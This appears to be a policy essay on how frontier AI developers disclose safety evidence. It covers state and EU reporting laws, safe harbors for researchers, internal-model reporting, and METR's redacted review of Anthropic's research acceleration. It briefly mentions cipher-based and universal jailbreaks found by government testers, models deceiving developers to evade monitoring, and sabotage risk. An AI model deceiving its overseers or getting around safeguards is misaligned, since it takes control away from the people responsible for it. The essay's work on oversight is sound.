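Forcing companies to disclose trade secrets could discourage research, because a company gains less from an expensive training method if rivals can read how it works. With frontier AI, disclosure could also help rivals build dangerous models sooner, which was part of Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that rivals who learn of an invention may also improve on it, so some of the company's loss benefits everyone else.

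Secrecy that keeps information from attackers also protects a company from criticism. An attacker could use a chart showing that a safety filter fails twice as often in Spanish as in English, but the chart would also embarrass the developer. If the developer asks to withhold it, outsiders can't easily tell which concern motivated the request. Cofone and Strandburg argue that because a claim of secrecy may be sincere or strategic, regulators should treat it as open to challenge.

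One way to test a company's reason for withholding a detail is to ask what a rival or attacker could do with it that they couldn't do already. If the answer is "very little", the company probably wants to avoid embarrassment. Someone outside the company needs to judge the answer, because a company that wants to withhold a detail also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosing it.

### Giving different audiences different information

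Many of these conflicts look worse than they are because people treat disclosure as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Cofone and Strandburg instead consider what each audience would do with the information. The people a system makes decisions about can use the information to correct mistakes or to get decisions they don't deserve. The public can use it to hold the company to account, and competitors can use it to copy the system or build a better one.

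Developers could give each audience the information it can put to good use. A company might publish its error rates, for example, but show its code only to regulators. Disclosure can also happen in stages, where a company starts with general facts and has to reveal more if those facts look worrying.

The audiences for disclosures about frontier AI also include people who want to use a model as a weapon. The public could learn the biological test's result, number of trials and main limitations. Vetted biologists could read the transcripts, and the developer's engineers could see the prompts that got past the safeguards. A rival developer might need only a description of the weakness.

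Similarly, in medicine, *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a US government summary of research on report cards, suggests that giving scores only to the doctors concerned might encourage them to improve without giving them a reason to avoid high-risk patients. But patients then couldn't use the scores to choose a surgeon. Private feedback also works best for people who already want to improve, since a bad surgeon who ignored a private score would face no outside pressure.

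Dividing information by audience has other weaknesses. The audiences overlap, since rivals and attackers can read whatever the public can, and a document given to fifty vetted experts may leak. The public also has to rely on intermediaries, such as auditors and regulators, who have their own interests. Whoever vets the experts can exclude critics.

Disclosure to intermediaries is better than full publication or full secrecy for most information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive. Full publication would give attackers the test transcripts, and full secrecy would leave the developer as the only judge of its own tests. For this approach to work, someone other than the developer must choose the intermediaries, and there must be more than one, so that readers don't have to rely on a single account.

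### Protecting researchers who have no agreement

Some of the most useful critics will never be among the evaluators a developer approves. A university researcher can test a public chatbot without permission, but safety testing normally includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which the terms of service often forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Even if it rarely does either, researchers who fear losing access may choose topics less likely to cause trouble with the company, while those on good terms with it continue their work.

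A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects researchers from these penalties if they follow certain rules. They might have to use only their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and report it privately before publishing. Protection depends on conduct, so a developer's critics qualify on the same terms as its supporters, and anyone who sells a working jailbreak is excluded regardless of job title.

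A company can offer a safe harbor immediately by changing its terms, but it can also withdraw the offer after an embarrassing report, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors. A law would last longer and cover every developer, but it would be harder to write, because a rule broad enough to protect unusual research might also protect an attacker who claims to be doing research.

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits can still lose their accounts. An automated system that suspends users for suspicious requests can't distinguish a biosecurity researcher from a would-be attacker, because both ask the same questions. Researchers could register in advance, but if the developer decides who may register, it can again favor people it is on good terms with. A university or an independent body could vet applicants instead, and the developer could agree to restore suspended accounts within a few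 days.

The rules also need a time limit on private reporting. If a researcher must stay silent until the developer fixes the flaw, the developer can keep the report from the public by leaving the flaw unfixed. A fixed delay of, say, 90 days gives the developer time to act and then lets the researcher publish. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has released the weights, people may already have copies that it can't fix, and the flaw in those copies will be just as dangerous after the delay. The researcher can then warn the public that the flaw exists, but should leave out the instructions for exploiting it.

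## Reporting capability findings to regulators

Independent researchers can test only the models a developer lets people use. Suppose that on February 10, 2027, a developer finds in testing that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer's engineers already use the model to write code. Outsiders don't know the model exists, so whether any government learns of the finding depends on what the developer has to report.

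California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting laws for developers of the most capable models, but none of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell a regulator promptly when a test reveals a dangerous capability.

### Why a dangerous test result is not an "incident"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

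- Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

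A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The February finding fits none of the four, because nobody was hurt and the model did what its testers asked. The regulator would instead learn of it through a periodic summary. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, defined as those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. If the next summary goes out on March 31, the state learns of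 the finding 49 days after the test. If the developer had made the discovery the day after sending a summary, it could have waited about three months to report it.

Even the slow route depends on how the developer classifies the test. If the test was meant to find out whether customers could misuse the model, the developer could argue that it assessed the risk of releasing the model, not of using it internally. A cautious lawyer would probably include the result, since engineers are already using the model, but a less cautious one could use the wording to justify leaving it out.

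The public would learn of the finding only if the developer released the model. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report, at or before release, summarizing its risk assessments and their results. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would therefore break the law by telling the public that its models had no such ability, but might not by keeping quiet about an unreleased model.

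### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions word for word, including the four kinds of incident. Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modeled largely on the California and New York laws.

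| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Regularly |
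| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the penalties come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

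New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating, so it can't gain time by dragging out the investigation. But the shorter deadline doesn't apply to the February finding, which isn't an incident in New York either and again wouldn't be reported until a summary.

Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also regulates auditors'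 conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report, and that neither California nor New York required independent audits when Illinois passed it.

An auditor with access to the developer's test records could compare them with the summaries the developer sent to the state and notice a missing result. But if the developer left the finding out of its March 2027 summary, the audit requirement would not begin for at least another nine months. And because the auditor checks compliance with the act, it might find no violation to report if the developer had a defensible reason for treating the test as outside the summary, even if the result was alarming.

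### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

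Under the code, a developer that puts a model on the market gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results. The model in the example isn't on the market in the ordinary sense, but Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the act may cover such models. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Recital 97, in the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption covers a model that speeds up commercial development.

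If this untested reading is right, the February finding belongs in a Model Report. Otherwise, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms and would not mention the finding.

The Commission has powers that the American states lack. Articles 91 to 93 of the act allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If reporting a finding would delay a release and cost the company $10 million in sales, not reporting it would cost less even if a single California fine were certain.

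### Federal proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state receives. But its main enforcement tool is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could break the rules for years without consequence if it used the model only internally.

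The bill was still a proposal in January 2026. In July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass legislation like his state's, the Springfield Business Journal reported. A federal executive order has raised the prospect of challenges to state AI laws, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order doesn't override them without further action by an agency or a court.

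If the federal government creates its own incident-reporting rules, California and New York can both let developers follow those instead. New York would still get a copy of every incident report a developer sent to federal authorities. California's law doesn't require this, so its emergency office could end up knowing less than it does now.

### Asking about a model nobody has mentioned

A regulator normally first decides whether an activity falls under its rules, then demands information, checks compliance and penalizes violations. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal models, the regulator can't complete the first step. To decide whether the rules cover a model, the regulator needs to know how much computing went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator can't compel the company to provide those facts until it has established that the rules apply.

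This is less of a problem with public models, because customers complain about them, journalists write about them and researchers test them. An internal model produces none of these signals. The Commission's power to demand documents is therefore of limited use for the February finding unless someone at the Commission already suspects that the model exists.

New York has solved part of the problem. From January 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and three people the state can contact. Regulators will then know which companies to question, but the statement doesn't have to list their models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue of at least $500 million.

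The AI Act comes closer to a register of models. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. A developer can often predict its computing use before training ends, so the notice could arrive before anyone has tested the finished model. How far the requirement applies to models that are never released outside the company depends on the same untested reading of the act.

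American states could adopt a similar rule and require a confidential notice whenever a training run passes the computing threshold. The notice would need only a codename, a date and the amount of computing used. It would reveal that a new model was coming, which rivals would like to know, but little about how the developer built it. The regulator could then ask for the test results by name.

The laws also leave developers to decide when an internal model has changed enough to report. Developers release public models in versions, but they can retrain an internal model every week and keep giving it new tools. Suppose a developer reports only changes that raise a model's success rate on hacking tasks by more than five percentage points. If the rate rises by one point a week, no weekly change triggers a report, even though the rate rises 13 points in a quarter. Comparing each version with the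 last one reported, instead of with the previous week's, would catch the cumulative increase.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty to report on what a model does, such as working with sensitive infrastructure or with reduced safeguards, regardless of what the company calls it. This targets the danger well but relies on the company's own description. A threshold based on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check and harder to evade, though it could miss a dangerous model that used little computing or catch a harmless one that used a lot.

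### What a report on internal models should contain

The state laws require summaries but specify almost nothing about their contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions. The paper includes models that are also on sale, as long as the developer uses them for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure.

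| Category | Examples of what the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where their abilities differ, scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of the computing used to run models internally |
| Usage | What tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
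| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls are in place, how the developer has tried to defeat them, and results on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, which behaviors the developer watches for, and what it will do if it sees them |

Because answering every question would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues pick four to answer first: which worrying behaviors the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. The second question would cover the February finding. A developer whose internal model can break into company networks, but whose public models cannot, would have to say so or give a false answer.

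They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of its internal models changes significantly. That alone might not speed up the February report, because the engineers are still using the model in the same way. They also discuss a proposal that would work better in this case, which would require the developer to update its report whenever something undermined its published argument that its internal use was safe. If that argument assumed the model couldn't break into networks, the test result would trigger an update. A routine report could be short if little had changed.

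Because some of the answers are sensitive, Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries and send the details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers already publish some information of this kind. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Claude Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against the developers. This seems too optimistic. A false record endangers a developer only if somebody discovers the truth, and a developer may retire an internal model without anyone outside ever hearing of it.

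### The Medicare delay

A government can wait months for news that directly concerns it. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI was aware of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10.

The government waited 10 to 14 weeks for the notice, including 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on the exact dates. If New York's deadline had applied, the notice would have been late whichever day in August OpenAI found out. Under California's deadline, it would have been late only if OpenAI had found out before August 26.

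Neither deadline would clearly have applied, however. Access to a health program isn't a critical safety incident unless it leads to deaths, injuries or enormous losses, or involves the kind of deception the laws describe. Even if it had qualified, the developer's standard report would have gone to state officials in California or New York. Only the 24-hour rule for imminent danger requires developers to contact whichever authority is appropriate, and the state laws don't otherwise require a developer to warn the organization its model has affected.

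The EU's code covers a broader list of serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity. A rule like that would have suited the Medicare case better. But all these deadlines start when the developer finds out, so none would have shortened the time between June and August. To shorten it, a developer has to monitor its models closely enough to notice incidents sooner, and a regulator has to be able to ask why a developer failed to do so.

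### What a regulator can do with a report

Even if the February finding reaches California's Office of Emergency Services in the March summary, SB 53 doesn't expressly empower the office to demand the test records behind it. The law requires the office to review incident reports but doesn't mention reviewing the summaries. If the developer writes that it "identified elevated cyber capabilities and applied appropriate safeguards", the office can't tell whether the model succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts or in 45.

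California's office may not be able to pass the warning on easily. SB 53 allows it and the Attorney General to send incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list the internal-use summaries. New York's office is explicitly allowed to share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, so it could alert a federal cybersecurity agency to the finding.

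New York's office has other advantages. Large developers pay its running costs, so its budget doesn't depend entirely on the legislature. It can also write rules that add to what developers must report or publish. It could, for example, require notice within 72 hours of any test result that crosses a danger threshold, which would cover the February finding that current requirements miss. The threshold would need careful drafting, because a developer that has to report bad results quickly has one more reason not to run the test.

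An office needs staff who understand the reports, whatever its powers. If ten developers each send four summaries a year and an expert needs 200 hours to check one against the underlying evidence, the work takes 8,000 hours a year, or four to five people working full time. A state can afford that, but hiring people who can judge a hacking test is harder because the developers are hiring them too. It is especially hard for an agency that usually deals with floods and wildfires.

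Confidentiality makes developers more willing to be candid. In California, incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. New York's act has a similar exemption, but it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and it may worry developers' lawyers until the state corrects it.

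The public gets only an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. With so few large developers, even an anonymous account may be easy to trace to a company, so the offices will be under pressure to keep it vague. Because these reports cover incidents, the February finding need not appear in them.

### Employees as a check on omissions

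If the developer leaves the finding out of its summary, its own staff are the most likely to notice. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

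These protections are strong, but they cover few people. To qualify, an employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who ran the February evaluation would probably qualify. An engineer who used the model to write code and noticed what it could do probably wouldn't, though California's general whistleblower law might still help.

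The provision also limits whom an employee can safely tell. It covers managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not outside evaluators. An employee fired for speaking to METR, as Korbak says he was, couldn't rely on it for that conversation.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Illinois requires an anonymous channel inside the company, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors. It also lets covered employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. California's SB 53 already requires an internal channel with much the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's law.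 Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act.

This check works better when more people know that a result is missing. If five employees know and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With 20 employees, it is 88%. These figures are only illustrative because real employees influence one another, but a developer that shares a bad result with only a few people makes a report much less likely. The developer may have a sound security reason for doing so. An auditor or regulator could partly compensate by asking to interview the testers.

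### Governments that run their own tests

A government can also learn about a dangerous capability by testing the model, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies non-public versions of their safety filters, and that testers there found ways around the filters, including ciphers that disguise requests and "universal" jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

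A quarterly summary would have been a poor substitute, since a developer can't summarize a weakness it hasn't found. With access to the February model, an institute could repeat the hacking test, try harder versions, and check whether the model's monitoring would stop an attack. It could also run the same test on several companies' models to learn whether the finding was unusual or every leading developer was about to have the same problem.

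But the institutes have generally depended on developers to invite them, and sometimes get only a few days to test. A developer that didn't want the February finding known could decline to offer the model. Developers are legally required to report to the state agencies, but not to let them test anything. Of the bodies discussed here, only the European Commission has a legal right both to information and to test, and it has been able to enforce these rights only since August 2026.

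The American and British institutes could keep their cooperative role if another agency handled enforcement, because a developer may be less open with testers who can fine it. If that agency received notice of every large training run, it could refer the most worrying models to an institute, which would test them and report its conclusions. A developer that refused the testing would then have to explain why to an agency that already knew the model existed.

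## Publishing conclusions when the evidence is withheld

When developers report confidentially to regulators, everyone else has to rely on the regulator's reading of those reports. The public has the same problem when an evaluator studies a developer's private data and can publish its conclusions but not its evidence. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the clearest example so far.

### The question and the access

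METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI in the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and people working on safeguards would have less time to keep up.

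The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's own summary, as relayed in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also received a large amount of data, including test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods over time, computing used for training, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents.

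The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the speedup collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably saved METR weeks, but it also means that a mistake in Anthropic's records could have carried over into METR's estimate.

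### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean they had risen by 19 points a year since.

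| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main calculation from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same calculation with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval allows for chance variation in the data but assumes that the method is right. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the result depends on the method, and at the bottom of that range Anthropic has barely accelerated. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

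METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Infobae notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In the example above, if the normal pace was 12 points a year, 19 points a year is only about 1.6 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the models' faster improvement. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

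NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the estimate of about two to most of the staff who worked on the study. One reason to take the majority seriously is that, according to thezvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were less likely to have read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

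### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic kept METR's main conclusions about risk in the public version but removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

The redactions affected METR's three questions differently. Readers can examine much of the case that progress has sped up, because the AECI results are public. But thezvi reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace. Readers have METR's answers to those two questions but little of the reasoning.

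Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that a roadmap for rivals would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is easy to believe for some of the evidence. A rival that learned which training methods had worked, or that a feared obstacle wasn't real, could save months of experiments.

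It is harder to judge whether all the missing evidence is like that. METR noted that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

METR did have some protection. Under its transparency approach, published in October, it could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had fewer rights here than under the embedded agreement it announced with Anthropic that month, which allows only narrow redactions.

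### Two versions of the same risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and could compare the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products.

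According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

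A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra explains, Anthropic must recognize "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the company might be to the threshold. Suppose the estimate was 1.9, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 37%. If the estimate had been 1.5, the chance would have been about 5%. Anthropic could have written "not yet by a factor of 2" in both cases. A regulator that wanted to act on a 20% chance would have needed the private version to know whether to act.

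According to the unraveling argument, a fully sceptical reader should take "less than two" to mean just under two, which would have been close to METR's 1.97. But few readers are that sceptical, and a safety report shouldn't rely on them to be.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence doesn't explain the public wording very well. A rival couldn't learn how to pass a factor of two from a sentence admitting that Anthropic might have done so. Anthropic may have considered its pace commercially sensitive in August, but by November it had let METR publish an estimate of about two.

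ETV Bharat quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's disagreement with Anthropic was fairly narrow, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

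By early November, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Who is right could depend on the baseline, because METR measured the speedup against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much.

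### What METR could and could not say in earlier reviews

METR had published its conclusions about confidential evidence several times before, but its readers had not always been so dependent on its judgement.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, so it could see what was withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

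METR's March 2026 review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version from February 11 and another it received on March 3, and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the second version, and promised a new review if any other changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get a favorable review of one document and publish a different one.

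METR also had some evidence of its own. METR (2026) lists, in the full text of the March review, its time-horizon tests of Opus 4.6 and early results from other evaluations, alongside a confidential version of Anthropic's report with five additional passages. An evaluator that has run its own tests on a model can notice when the developer's account of it looks wrong. In the November study, METR had to rely much more on data from Anthropic.

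The review of May 2026 was the most critical. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case for low risk from automated research, and one of METR's main objections was to the staff survey. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. Six months later, METR concluded that such an acceleration was probably under way.

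That review also shows that evidence can be missing without a visible redaction. Anthropic's report had no blacked-out passages for METR to judge, because Anthropic had summarized its internal tests, monitoring and survey instead of printing them. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A reader who looked only for redactions could have thought the report was complete.

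Later that month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed whether AI agents used inside four companies might operate without authorization. METR stated that, except where noted, no information important to its conclusions had been redacted for any of the companies. Readers who distrusted METR could therefore follow most of the argument for themselves. In November, METR had to tell readers almost the opposite about redacted information.

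### How far to trust a conclusion without its evidence

A conclusion can still be informative when the evidence behind it is secret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. An evaluator with full access reports a doubling 80% of the time when there has been one, and 20% of the time when there hasn't. After it reports a doubling, the reader's estimate should rise to

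0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

Now suppose the reader also thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator's report is worthless, meaning it would announce a doubling half the time whatever the truth. The reader's estimate then rises only to about 44%. Publishing the evidence would help this reader most, because they could judge the argument without trusting the people who made it. Redaction therefore weakens a report most for readers who already distrust the evaluator or the company, and they are often the people an independent review is supposed to convince.

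A developer could also mislead readers by redacting only the evidence against the evaluator's conclusion, which would make the published case look too strong. In this study the redactions probably had the opposite effect. Most of what METR found convincing is missing, so people who judge only the public evidence are likely to be less convinced than METR was. thezvi likewise reads the report as the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to make.

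Outsiders can also build on a conclusion published without its evidence, although they can't correct a mistake in it. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, worked out how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall pace. In her model, progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each had contributed 1 unit a year, doubling the total from 2 to 4 while compute still adds 1 would require methods to contribute 3, three times as much as before. If methods had already contributed most of the progress, they would need to speed up less, perhaps 2.5 times.

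Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't grow faster, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which means output has to rise 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because the easiest ideas run out first.

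Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But METR considered those polls very weak evidence, and a rough model that happens to match them doesn't make them much stronger. The calculation also assumes that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that. If a different cause explained half of the acceleration, Cotra's figure would be much too high.

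Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that this kind of dependence is a problem for the whole field. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice partly because accountants follow settled rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Outside researchers need to see the evidence to argue about which methods work. If only a few evaluators see it, the rules that would make their opinions trustworthy will take longer to develop.

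### What a usable report contains

Until such rules exist, evaluators can at least make it clear what readers are taking on trust. The METR reviews suggest the following contents.

| Part | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Scope | The question, the dates, and which versions of the models and documents it reviewed |
| Access | What it saw, who selected the data, and what it asked for but didn't get |
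| Methods | How it reached each estimate, and how much the estimate changes with other reasonable choices |
| Limits | What the evidence can't settle, and how far the evaluators disagreed |
| Redactions | What kind of evidence is missing, who removed it and why, and which conclusions depend on it |
| Conflicts of interest | Payment, free services, other work with the company and personal ties |

The section on redactions is the hardest to write, because the evaluator has to describe evidence it can't reveal. The evaluator could publish two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence, without showing a rival how to train a better model. Estimates of 1.9 and 2 would show readers that the withheld evidence had hardly changed the answer, while estimates of 1.4 and 2 would show that their trust in the higher figure depended mostly on evidence they couldn't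 see.

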